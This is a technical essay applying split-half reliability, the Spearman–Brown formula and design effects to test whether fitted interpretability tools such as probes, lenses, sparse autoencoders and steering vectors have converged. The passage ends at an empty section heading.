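# Split-Half Reliability as a Convergence Test for Probes, Lenses, Sparse Dictionaries and Steering Vectors

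## What is fitted, and what it means for a fit to converge

Split-half reliability measures how much a result depends on the particular data used to produce it. Researchers split the data at random into two non-overlapping halves, make the same measurement on each, and compare the results. Psychologists devised the method for mental tests, but it also suits interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because many interpretability tools are estimates fitted to data, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different tool. If the two halves produce nearly the same tool, more data of the same kind will change it little; otherwise, the tool still depends partly on the particular sample.

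The instruments in question are probes, lenses, sparse dictionaries and steering vectors. A *fitted tool* is any of these whose numbers come from data.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to this vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier components have written into it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the model uses those scores to predict the next token.

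The numbers at a chosen layer and position are an *activation*, a vector h with d entries. In the small open model OLMo-2 1B, d is 2,048; in Llama 2-7B-Chat it is 4,096. The vector h is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is a fixed mixture of the d numbers. Directions are better units of study than single entries, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. For many concepts, researchers have found a direction such that the projection of h onto it tracks how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues list enough counterexamples to treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

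### Four kinds of fitted tool

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activation. Its training data are labelled activations, for instance from sentences marked as moral or neutral. The probe computes ŷ = g(w·h + b), where g converts the sum into a probability. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b so that the predictions match the labels. This gives d + 1 numbers, and the d weights form a direction. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can recover the property from the activation, but it does not show that the model uses the property.

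A *lens* translates an activation from the middle of the model into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to a middle layer as though it were the last. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) put the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders into one scheme, and note that only the logit lens needs no training data. It therefore has nothing that could converge. The tuned lens first applies a correction, Ah + b, to the activation h, with a separate A and b for each layer. It is trained on ordinary unlabeled text to bring its predicted distribution over tokens as close as possible to the model's final one. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also places a matrix before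 the unembedding. This matrix is the average effect, over token positions and 1,000 prompts, of a small change at that layer on the final layer. Both methods produce a d × d matrix for each layer, which has nearly 17 million entries at d = 4,096.

A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. An encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder returns ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. Training uses a very large number of unlabelled activations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained reference dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 features with a budget of 500 million tokens. Each feature consists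 of an encoder direction, a decoder direction and an offset. People or language models name the features after training by looking at the texts on which they are active.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model generates text, in order to push its behaviour one way. The common recipe is a difference of means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The model processes the question once with the impatient answer already filled in and once with the patient one. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives one difference vector, and the steering vector is the mean over n such pairs:

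s = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ)

For each behaviour, Braun took 500 activations, two from each of 250 pairs, at the output of layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and computed a single vector of 4,096 numbers from them.

Steering vectors of this kind and Jacobian lenses are averages, so the same data always give the same numbers. Probes, tuned lenses and sparse autoencoders are usually fitted by an optimiser, which starts from initial parameter values, often random, and adjusts them step by step to lower a loss.

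### A fit and its target

The *target* of a fitting procedure is the value it would reach with unlimited data from the same source. The *sampling error* is the gap between a fit and its target that exists only because the number of examples is finite. Suppose a steering vector has two entries and is fitted by averaging difference vectors, one from each pair of prompts. The differences scatter around the target (4, 3), a vector of length 5, with a standard deviation of 10 in each coordinate. An average of 20 differences is typically about 3.2 away from the target, so one sample might give (6, 1) and another (2, 5). An average of 2,000 is typically about 0.32 away, so two samples might give (4.2, 2.8) and (3.8, 3.2). In this example, using a hundred times as much data reduces the sampling error to about a tenth.

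Some error remains however much data one collects, because the tool's form cannot express what it should capture. This error is called the *bias floor*. If the form allowed only horizontal vectors, (a, 0), the target would be (4, 0), and with more data the fit would settle there, 3 units away from (4, 3). Braun describes the same tension in steering methods, between approximation error and estimation error. A simple form, such as one added vector, takes few examples to estimate but may be unable to produce the change that the behaviour requires. A flexible form could produce it, but many versions fit a small sample equally well, and most of them generalise badly. From experiments on 36 behaviours, Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction is too crude an approximation of the behaviour, that is, where the bias floor is high.

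*Seed variance* is the difference between fits that comes from random initialisation or the order of the data, with the data held fixed. An average has no seed variance. A two-dimensional example that does have it is the task of drawing two perpendicular axes through the origin so that coordinates along them reproduce every point in a cloud. Any perpendicular pair does this perfectly, so the pair the procedure returns depends on the random start, whether the cloud has 20 points or 2,000.

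### Three questions in one

The question of whether a fit has converged can mean three things. The first is whether more data would change the fit. This is a question about sampling error, and it is the one that split halves address. The second is whether another seed would change the fit. If it would, any remedy lies in the optimiser or the form of the tool. The third is whether the target is the right thing to measure. The bias floor matters here, and so does validity, the degree to which a tool measures what it is said to measure.

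The answers can differ completely. If the impatient answer to the dollar question were always option B, the average difference would mix impatience with the letter B. It would have no seed variance, and with enough pairs its sampling error would be negligible, but adding more would only make the estimate of that mixture more precise.

Ghosh and colleagues separate the first two questions formally for sparse autoencoders. They compare a dictionary trained on a full sample with one trained on a fixed random fraction of it, and prove that the two converge to the same features, apart from their order, as the sample grows. The proof requires that both runs use the same objective, that the loss on each sample approaches the population loss, that training gets near the lowest available loss, and that all settings with the lowest population loss contain the same features. Only the second condition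 concerns sampling error in the strict sense. If several different dictionaries have the lowest loss, the seed determines which one training finds, even with unlimited data. None of the four conditions concerns whether the features are the right ones to look for.

### Cosine similarity

Comparing two fits requires a measure of likeness, and for directions the usual one is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

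cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two averages of 20 above, (6, 1) and (2, 5), have a cosine similarity of 0.52, which is an angle of 59 degrees. The two averages of 2,000 reach 0.99. A value of 0.5 could easily be luck in two dimensions but not in 2,048, where unrelated random directions are almost perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.02 in size. Even so, two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, which is far from the same direction.

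Cosine similarity ignores length. This hardly matters for a probe, since rescaling w and b together changes the probe's confidence but not its classifications. For a steering vector, length determines how strongly it shifts the model's activations, so two vectors with a cosine similarity of 1 can still have different effects. Lens matrices can be compared with the same formula after each is flattened into a vector. The features of two dictionaries must be matched first, because feature 12 in one need not correspond to feature 12 in the other.

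A more serious weakness of cosine similarity is that it weights every dimension equally, although only the dimensions along which the data vary can affect what a probe does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in one set of activations with 8,192 dimensions. The rest contribute mostly noise to the cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested probes on a dataset they weren't trained on, and checked how well their similarity to a probe trained on that dataset predicted their performance. Similarity accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every condition when the cosine weighted dimensions by the covariance of the data, but only 6% to 72% with plain cosine. Because plain cosine compares parameters, two probes with a low cosine may still have much higher *functional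 agreement*, the similarity of what two fits output or do.

### Why a flat curve does not settle the first question

Researchers often stop when the training loss or accuracy levels off. A loss that is flat over training steps shows that the optimiser has little left to gain on the data it was given, but the loss on a fresh sample may be lowest at different parameter values. Plotting the score against the amount of data is better, but very different fits can have the same score, because the score is a single number and a fit has thousands or millions of parameters.

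Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that multiplying a sparse autoencoder's encoder by a scalar and dividing its decoder by the same scalar leaves every reconstruction unchanged. (The scalar must be positive, and the encoder's offsets must be multiplied by it too.) The feature directions also stay the same, so the rescaling doesn't affect a cosine comparison.

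Rotation is worse. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for a linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of unit length. Let Q be any rotation and replace W by W′ = WQ. The reconstruction of an activation h is WWᵀh, and

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

so both decoders reconstruct every input identically. Their features differ all the same. With two features and a rotation of 45 degrees, each new feature has a cosine of only 0.71 with each old one, and a concept that one feature used to carry alone is now spread evenly over both. A probe that reads all the features together loses nothing. Anyone who studies features one at a time is looking at different objects. The sparsity penalty in a real sparse autoencoder favours some rotations over others, so the proof does not carry over directly, but it does establish that reconstruction by itself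 cannot identify features.

Probes also have this problem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six categories of moral content at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and was trained on 64 sentences, so many different boundaries could separate the two classes perfectly. Accuracy on held-out sentences reached 100% for every category, and the probe for authority scored 100% at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson then redrew the training pairs at random with replacement 200 times and refitted the probes each time. In the first six layers, the new directions had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.74 to 0.80 with the originals. In later layers it was mostly above 0.80. Directions fitted to two separate samples would probably have agreed less, since each redrawn set shared most of its sentences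 with the original. The accuracy figures, which are based on at most 16 test sentences per category, do not reflect this variation in direction.

The same gap appears in sparse autoencoders trained on far more data. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries for the model Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and very close to it from 25 million on. But for one common design, only 2% of features had a close counterpart in the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. A close counterpart is one with a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

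## Split-half reliability in mental testing

A score on a vocabulary test depends partly on which words happened to be on it, much as a probe's direction depends on the sentences in its training set. Between 1904 and 1951, psychologists worked out how to measure that dependence. Most of their reasoning also applies to fitted vectors.

### True scores and errors

Classical test theory treats an observed score x as the sum of a true score t and an error e:

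x = t + e

The true score is the average that a person would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. Errors average out to zero and do not correlate with true scores, so the variances add: σ²ₓ = σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ. *Reliability* is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

R = σ²ₜ / σ²ₓ

William Revelle's textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives an example in which students report their age after privately flipping a coin, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. The coin contributes an error variance of 1. If the students' real ages have a variance of 4, the reliability of the answers is 4/5, or 0.80. In a class of students closer in age, with a variance of only 0.25, reliability falls to 0.20. Reliability therefore depends on how much the people differ as well as on how noisy the procedure is. Constant errors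 do not lower it, so if every student added a year, all the answers would be wrong but reliability would be 1.

We can't observe t, so we can't compute R from its definition. Charles Spearman solved this by measuring everyone twice, with what psychologists now call *parallel tests*. Each person has the same true score on both tests, the error variances are equal, and the errors are independent. The covariance of the two scores is then σ²ₜ, because independent errors add nothing to it. Dividing by σ²ₓ gives R, so the correlation between two parallel tests is the reliability of either one. A test's correlation with the true score is higher, at √R, because the true score contains no error.

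The method's weak point is its assumption that the tests are parallel. Two tests yield only two variances and a covariance, which are just enough to solve for the unknowns if we assume the tests are parallel, but not enough to check that assumption as well, which takes at least four tests.

### From half a test to a whole one

A second parallel test takes a lot of work to write, and giving the same test twice inflates the agreement between scores because people remember their answers. The split-half method gets two measurements from one sitting.

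1. Divide the items into two halves. Odd against even items is better than first half against second, because later items are often harder and people tire.
2. Score each half separately for every person.
3. Correlate the two sets of scores across people. This correlation is the split-half agreement, r.
4. Correct r for length, since it describes a test half as long as the real one.

For the correction, write the half scores as t + e₁ and t + e₂, with true variance T and error variance E in each half. Their correlation is r = T/(T + E). The full score is the sum, 2t + e₁ + e₂. Doubling t multiplies its variance by four, but two independent errors have only twice the variance of one, since they partly cancel. So

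R = 4T / (4T + 2E) = 2T / (2T + E),

and dividing top and bottom by T + E gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.80, the full test has a reliability of 1.60/1.80, or 0.89. The same argument for a test k times as long as the piece with reliability r gives the general form:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k shows how much longer a test must be to gain the last few points of reliability. With r = 0.80 for a half, reaching 0.95 takes 4.75 halves, or nearly two and a half full tests, and reaching 0.99 takes more than twelve full tests.

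Spearman and William Brown published the formula in adjacent articles in the *British Journal of Psychology* in 1910, and they apparently found it independently. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (1997), considers Brown's proof more elegant and sees the influence of the statistician George Udny Yule in it.

### One split among billions

A test of 40 items can be split into equal halves in about 69 billion ways. Different splits can give different reliability estimates, so an estimate from a single split depends partly on chance. For example, suppose a test has three vocabulary items and three arithmetic items, all with variance 1. Items of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and items of different kinds at 0.1. There are ten ways to split this test into equal halves. Putting vocabulary in one half and arithmetic in the other gives r = 0.14 and a corrected reliability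 of 0.24. Each of the other nine splits mixes the two kinds and gives r = 0.63 and a corrected reliability of 0.77.

One remedy is to split at random many times and average. The other is to find the average directly, with the coefficient that Lee Cronbach named alpha in 1951:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total score)

Here k is the number of items. In the example, the item variances add up to 6 and the total score has a variance of 15, so alpha is 6/5 × (1 − 6/15) = 0.72, which is exactly the mean of the ten corrected values. (When halves have unequal variances, alpha equals the mean given by a slightly different split-half formula.) The formula was in use before it was called alpha. As Traub recounts, Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson were troubled by the number of possible splits and in 1937 derived the version for items marked right or wrong. Louis Guttman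 published the general formula in 1945, as a lower bound on reliability.

Alpha equals reliability only if the items all reflect the same differences between people and their errors are independent. If the errors are independent but the items' content is mixed, alpha is too low. In an extreme case that Truman Kelley pointed to in 1942, a test whose items have no covariance with one another has an alpha of zero, yet could still correlate reasonably well with a similar test. A respectable alpha also doesn't show that a test measures only one thing. If all six items in the example correlated at 0.3, alpha would again be 0.72, but every split would also give 0.72. Averaging the splits hides their spread, which is a reason to keep the individual values when splitting at random.

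### Attenuation and the ceiling

Spearman's original interest, in 1904, was in what error does to the correlation between two different things. Suppose x and y are noisy measures with independent errors. The errors leave the covariance unchanged but inflate both standard deviations, so the observed correlation is weaker than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(RₓR_y)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities recovers the true correlation. This is the *correction for attenuation*. Lengthening the test reduces the attenuation. As Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out, testing more people doesn't remove it and only makes the estimate of the weakened correlation more precise.

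Karl Pearson disputed the correction. He had found that brothers correlate at about 0.5 in both mental and physical traits, and Spearman argued that the figure for mental ability should be 0.8 after correction. Pearson replied that the formula was plainly wrong because it sometimes gave correlations above 1. Spearman answered that sampling error in the inputs could cause this, and that the result should then be set to 1. Brown raised a more serious objection, that errors in different measurements might not be independent. Spearman accepted that this could happen, for instance if a person was ill on the day of both tests, but held that the solution was a better experiment.

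A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed √(RₓR_y). Even if y is free of error, the limit is √Rₓ, called the *reliability ceiling* of x. This limit assumes independent errors, and sampling luck can push an observed correlation above it. If the two halves correlate at r = 0.80, R is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94.

Researchers now use these formulas on language models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed on each question. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Since each change was calculated from only 20 answers with the pseudo-words and 20 without, noise might have hidden a real relationship. To check, they split each model's answers at random 200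 times and correlated the halves across questions. These correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 for the eight models, which implies full-sample reliabilities of at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would therefore still have shown up as 0.22 or more, so noise alone can't explain the average of zero.

It is easy to mistake r for the ceiling. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 play residents of the Baltimore area and predict, among other things, how far conservatives and liberals would differ on each new survey question. They then split the real respondents at random 1,000 times. The differences in one half had a median correlation of 0.35 with those in the other, and the main results table labels this figure the ceiling. But a version of the model fine-tuned on older survey data correlated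 at 0.47 with the half-samples. As Bafna and colleagues explain in their appendix, a prediction has no sampling noise of its own, so it can agree with a half-sample better than the other half does. The ceiling is √0.35, or 0.59, for a half-sample and about 0.72 for the full one. (The formulas are approximate here, because these are rank correlations.)

On the differences between full-time workers and the unemployed, the original model correlated at 0.57 with the full sample, well below the ceiling of about 0.84. Comparing 0.57 with the correlation of 0.55 between the halves would wrongly suggest that the model had reached the limit of what the data can show.

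### Prompts as items, coordinates as people

In the Baltimore survey, the respondents served as the test items. The researchers averaged over them and compared the averages across questions. Traub notes that the theory applies to any collection of objects, not just people, so it also applies to the coordinates of a vector.

| | Mental test | Baltimore survey | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over | test items | respondents | prompt pairs |
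| Compared across | people | survey questions | coordinates |
| True score | a person's average over endless similar items | the value in the whole population | the target's value in that coordinate |

To apply the method to a steering vector, researchers divide the prompt pairs at random, average each half into a vector, and use the cosine similarity of the two vectors as r. The vector version of Spearman–Brown has the same form, with squared length in place of variance. Prompts suit the method better than test items in one respect. If the model's memory is cleared between prompts, earlier prompts can't affect later ones through fatigue or recall, so a random split gives halves that differ only by chance. A problem like Spearman's ill test-taker can still occur, though. If every prompt shares a template, both halves include the template's contribution, which counts as true score.

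The analogy is weaker where coordinates take the place of people. One candidate's lucky guess doesn't affect another's score, but one odd prompt shifts all 4,096 coordinates of a steering vector in a correlated pattern. The Spearman–Brown formula still holds, because its derivation requires errors to be independent between the halves, not between the people. But the usual margin of error for a correlation is no longer valid. With 4,096 independent people, chance correlations would be around 1/√4096, or 0.016. If the noise varies along only 100 dimensions, they would be closer to 0.1. A confidence interval computed from the number of coordinates can therefore be several times too narrow, so the interval has to be computed by resampling the prompts.

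Cosine similarity also differs from the ordinary correlation, which first subtracts the mean from each list of numbers. That makes sense for test scores, because a harder half lowers everybody's score but preserves the differences between people. For directions, subtracting the mean can change the answer completely. The vectors (10, 11, 9) and (10, 9, 11) have a correlation of −1 but a cosine of 0.99. They point almost the same way, so the cosine is the right measure of whether two directions agree. But two halves can have a cosine of 0.99 because they share one large component, even if they disagree about everything else, as these two vectors do.

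Factor analysis explains the correlations among many tests by a few underlying factors, and describes each factor by a list of *loadings*, one per test. In 1951, Ledyard Tucker proposed comparing factors from different samples with a *congruence coefficient*, which is the cosine similarity of their lists of loadings. Unlike a correlation, it does not subtract the mean of each list, because a loading of zero means that the test is unrelated to the factor. Before comparing factors, analysts must also decide which factor in one sample corresponds to which in the other, just as researchers must match the features of two sparse dictionaries.

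The formula 2r/(1 + r) is sound for steering vectors because the vector from all the prompts is exactly the mean of the two half vectors. It is only an approximation for tools that are not averages, such as probes, since a probe fitted to all the data is generally not the mean of two probes fitted to halves. One can test the approximation by fitting probes to separate quarters of the data, applying the formula to their agreement, and checking whether the result matches the agreement between probes fitted to halves.

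Brain imaging offers a precedent for that harder case. In 2002, Stephen Strother and colleagues described NPAIRS, a framework for judging analyses of brain scans by repeated split-half resampling. They divide the scanned subjects into two groups and fit a model to each group to distinguish the experimental conditions. Each model yields a map with one value per location in the brain. The framework then measures how well each model predicts the conditions in the other group's scans and how strongly the two maps correlate across locations. NPAIRS reports both measures because a choice of analysis that improves prediction can make the maps less reproducible. Similarly, measuring only the accuracy of the moral-content probes in OLMo-2 1B would not have revealed how unsteady they were.

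## How the error of an average shrinks with sample size

Steering vectors and Jacobian lenses are averages, so their sampling error shrinks predictably as the sample grows. This lets us estimate the reliability of the full fit from the agreement between two halves. It also explains why some checks that resemble a split-half test overstate reliability.

### The square-root law

Suppose example i contributes the vector xᵢ = t + eᵢ. Here t is the target and eᵢ is noise that averages zero and is independent of the noise in every other example. Let s² be the total variance of the noise, meaning its variance added up over all coordinates, which is also the average squared length of eᵢ. The mean of n examples then misses the target by

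(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Squaring the length of the sum in brackets gives n squared lengths, which average s² each, and many cross terms of the form eᵢ·eⱼ. The cross terms average zero because the noise vectors are independent. The mean squared error is therefore ns²/n², or s²/n, and its square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) error, is

s / √n

Halving the error takes four times the data. In the earlier two-dimensional example with the target (4, 3), s² is 10² + 10² = 200, which accounts for the errors of 3.2 and 0.32 given there. On a log-log plot, the error falls along a straight line with slope −1/2.

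The law also holds for matrices, since a matrix is a long vector written in rows. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses it for a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs a fixed distance apart. With P independently sampled pairs, the typical noise in each entry is proportional to 1/√P. In a Jacobian lens, each prompt contributes one matrix, and s² is the sum of the variances of its entries.

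### Half the distance between two halves

The law cannot yet be used on real data, because s is unknown and the error is a distance from an unknown target. Splitting the data solves both problems. Let A = t + e_A be the average of one half of the examples and B = t + e_B the average of the other. Each half has n/2 examples, so its mean squared error is 2s²/n. Now compare two quantities:

error of the full average = (A + B)/2 − t = (e_A + e_B)/2

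half the difference between the halves = (A − B)/2 = (e_A − e_B)/2

The error of the full average, (e_A + e_B)/2, and half the difference between the two half-averages, (e_A − e_B)/2, differ only in a sign. In the squared length, the sign affects only the cross term e_A·e_B, which averages zero, so both have a mean squared length of (2s²/n + 2s²/n)/4 = s²/n. Half the distance between the half-averages therefore has the same RMS size as the error of the full average, and computing it doesn't require t, which cancels in the subtraction.

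The two quantities are equal on average but not in every split. Two halves of ten pairs each might have means of (7, 0) and (1, 6). Half the distance between them is 4.2, yet their average is (4, 3), which is exactly the true mean. A single split is much more trustworthy when the noise varies in many directions. If the noise is normally distributed with equal variance in 100 directions, the half-distance is typically within about 7% of its RMS value, compared with nearly 50% in two dimensions.

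Sometimes an average is already computed in two halves. For *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a published Jacobian lens for the model Inkling, two machines each processed a different set of 125 prompts for 18.6 hours. The final matrices are the means of the two results, so anyone who has both parts can find the half-distance by subtraction.

### From distance to cosine

A half-distance of 3 is alarming if the target has length 5 and negligible if it has length 500. The *noise ratio* puts the two on the same scale:

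q = s² / ‖t‖²

In the two-dimensional example, q is 200/25, or 8. To express the cosine between the halves in terms of q, start with its ingredients:

A·B = ‖t‖² + t·e_A + t·e_B + e_A·e_B

‖A‖² = ‖t‖² + 2t·e_A + ‖e_A‖²

If the noise spreads over many directions, little of it lies along the target or along the noise of the other half. The products t·e_A, t·e_B and e_A·e_B are then negligible, and ‖e_A‖² is close to its average, 2s²/n. The same holds for B, so the split-half agreement is

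r = ‖t‖² / (‖t‖² + 2s²/n) = 1 / (1 + 2q/n)

Two independent fits that each use n examples have half as much noise variance, and agree at

R = 1 / (1 + q/n)

Substituting the first formula into 2r/(1 + r) gives the second, so the Spearman–Brown correction for test scores also applies to cosines. The cosine between the full fit and the target is 1/√(1 + q/n), or √R, because only the fit is noisy.

If r = 0.80, then 2q/n = 0.25 and q/n = 0.125, which gives R = 1/1.125 = 0.89 and a cosine of 0.94 with the target. The error is still √0.125, or 35%, of the target's length. If the fit used 200 prompts, q is 25, and reducing the error to 10% of the target's length would take q/0.01, or 2,500 prompts.

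These formulas can fail when the noise isn't spread over many directions. If it lies in only a few, two averages of pure noise can have a large cosine by chance. If it lies along the target, so that examples differ in strength but not direction, the cosine is nearly 1 however large q is. The half-distance result holds in both cases, which is a reason to report it next to the cosine.

Microscopists use the same mathematics. In cryo-electron microscopy, they reconstruct a three-dimensional map of a molecule from many noisy images and correlate maps made from two halves of the data. *Current approaches for the fitting and refinement of atomic models* (Nicholls, Tykac and colleagues, 2018) derives the same ceiling, √(2r/(1 + r)), for the correlation between an atomic model and the full map. If the half-maps correlate at r = 0.5, the limit is 0.82. A model that exceeds it has probably fitted some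 of the noise and should be investigated. *Correlative light and soft X-ray tomography of in situ mesoscale heterochromatin structure* applies the 2r/(1 + r) correction to images of cell nuclei.

Even low values of r can be informative. *Reliable cryo-EM resolution estimation with modified Fourier shell correlation* converts a half-map correlation of 0.143 into a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.17, using r/(1 − r), which is n/(2q) in the notation used here. Yet the full map's correlation with the truth, √R, is about 0.50.

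Machine-learning engineers call q the *gradient noise scale*. The gradient is the direction that training uses to adjust a model's parameters, averaged over a batch of examples. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its noise scale in 433 training runs without comparing directions. They used the length of the average, which noise increases. The expected squared length of an average of n examples is ‖t‖² + s²/n, so measuring it at two values of n gives two equations for the two unknowns. In the running example, the expected squared lengths are 45 for 10 pairs and 35 for 20 pairs, which gives s² = 200 and ‖t‖² = 25. Dividing s² by the average's own squared length would make q too small, because noise adds to that length.

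In language models, Aach and colleagues found noise scales of up to about a million tokens. At that batch size, q/n is 1, so by the formulas above the gradient has a cosine of only 0.71 with its target. In their image diffusion models, the noise scale was on the order of hundreds of images. Even for one language model trained on one dataset, the noise scale varied nearly tenfold with the learning rate, so the value of q in one setting does not reliably predict its value in another.

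### Comparing a part with the whole

Researchers often fit a tool to a subset of the data and compare it with the fit to the full dataset, rather than comparing two halves. Braun, for example, computed steering vectors from random subsets of a set of 500 activation pairs and took their cosine with the vector from all 500. This *nested comparison* inflates the measured similarity because the subset is part of the full dataset.

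Let S be the average of m examples and W the average of all N, including those m. The noise in W contains m/N times the noise in S, so the product of the two noise vectors no longer averages zero. It averages (m/N) × (s²/m) = s²/N. The shared noise counts as agreement:

cos(S, W) = (1 + q/N) / √((1 + q/m)(1 + q/N)) = √((1 + q/N) / (1 + q/m))

For pure noise, q is infinite and this becomes √(m/N). A steering vector with no signal, fitted on 50 of 500 pairs, would have a cosine of 0.32 with the vector fitted on all 500. The cosine would rise to 0.71 at 250 pairs and 0.95 at 450. At m = N it is exactly 1 regardless of the signal, because the two fits are the same. A curve that climbs smoothly towards 1 is therefore not evidence of convergence.

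The table shows how much higher a nested comparison at half the data comes out than a comparison of two separate halves.

| Error as a share of the target's length | Half with other half (r) | Full fit with independent full fit (R) | Full fit with target (√R) | Half with whole (nested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 35% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
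| 316% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| No signal | 0 | 0 | – | 0.71 |

A nested cosine can still be converted to a split-half cosine by solving the formula for q. At half the data, for example, a nested cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a split-half cosine of 0.80. The distance between S and W has a similar problem, because its mean square is s²(1/m − 1/N), whereas the mean squared error of S is s²/m. At a tenth of the data, the root-mean-square distance is only 5% below the root-mean-square error of S, but at nine tenths it is less than a third of that error. On a log-log plot, the distance curve bends downwards as m approaches N, which looks like unusually fast convergence.

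When S is computed from exactly half the data, S − W equals half the difference between the averages of the two halves. The length of S − W is then a fair estimate of the error of W, but not of the error of S.

### Tokens and templates

The law counts independent examples, and tokens from the same text are not independent. Suppose the examples come in clusters of m, such as m tokens per prompt, and let ρ be the correlation between the noise of two examples in the same cluster. Their cross terms now average ρs² instead of zero. Each example has m − 1 neighbours in its cluster, so the mean squared error becomes

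(s²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the second factor the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 prompts of 100 tokens each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 10,000 tokens give an effective sample size (n_eff) of about 917. Longer prompts would barely help, because n_eff cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here. Doubling the number of prompts would double n_eff. The error therefore keeps its slope of −1/2 as one adds prompts of a fixed length, but levels off as one lengthens the prompts.

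Clusters of unequal size increase the error of an average more than their mean size suggests, because a large cluster contains many more pairs of observations. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For nine prompts of 100 tokens and one of 1,100, this gives 650, whereas the mean length is 200.

The split must also keep clusters whole, with all of a prompt's tokens in the same half. If every prompt contributes half its tokens to A and half to B, the noise shared by a prompt's tokens is the same in both halves and cancels in the subtraction. In the example with 100 prompts, this would make the half-distance about 3.5 times smaller than the real error.

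Activations within a text depend strongly on each other. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Tokens therefore can't be treated as independent draws, although the 80% figure isn't ρ, since 500 vectors together can explain much of the variance even if each resembles the current one only slightly. *EpiKV* (2026), a study of how to shrink a language model's memory of earlier tokens, accordingly counts reasoning traces rather than tokens. One of its datasets had an effective sample size of only 8, which left a standard error of about 0.35 on a correlation.

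The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. Noonan sampled whole documents totaling about 1,000 sentences, scored the sentences, and estimated percentiles of the scores. The sample was equivalent to about 217 independent sentences for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. The second figure was larger because sentences from the same document were less alike in whether they exceeded the higher threshold. Two layers of one lens, fitted to the same prompts, could likewise have different effective sample sizes.

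Prompts can form clusters as well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to safety benchmarks, where many prompts often come from a few templates. Contrast pairs for steering vectors are often made the same way. If 250 pairs came from 10 templates, 25 from each, and ρ were 0.2, their average would be only as precise as the average of about 43 independent pairs. Adding more pairs from the same templates could not raise that number above 50.

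### Other departures from the slope

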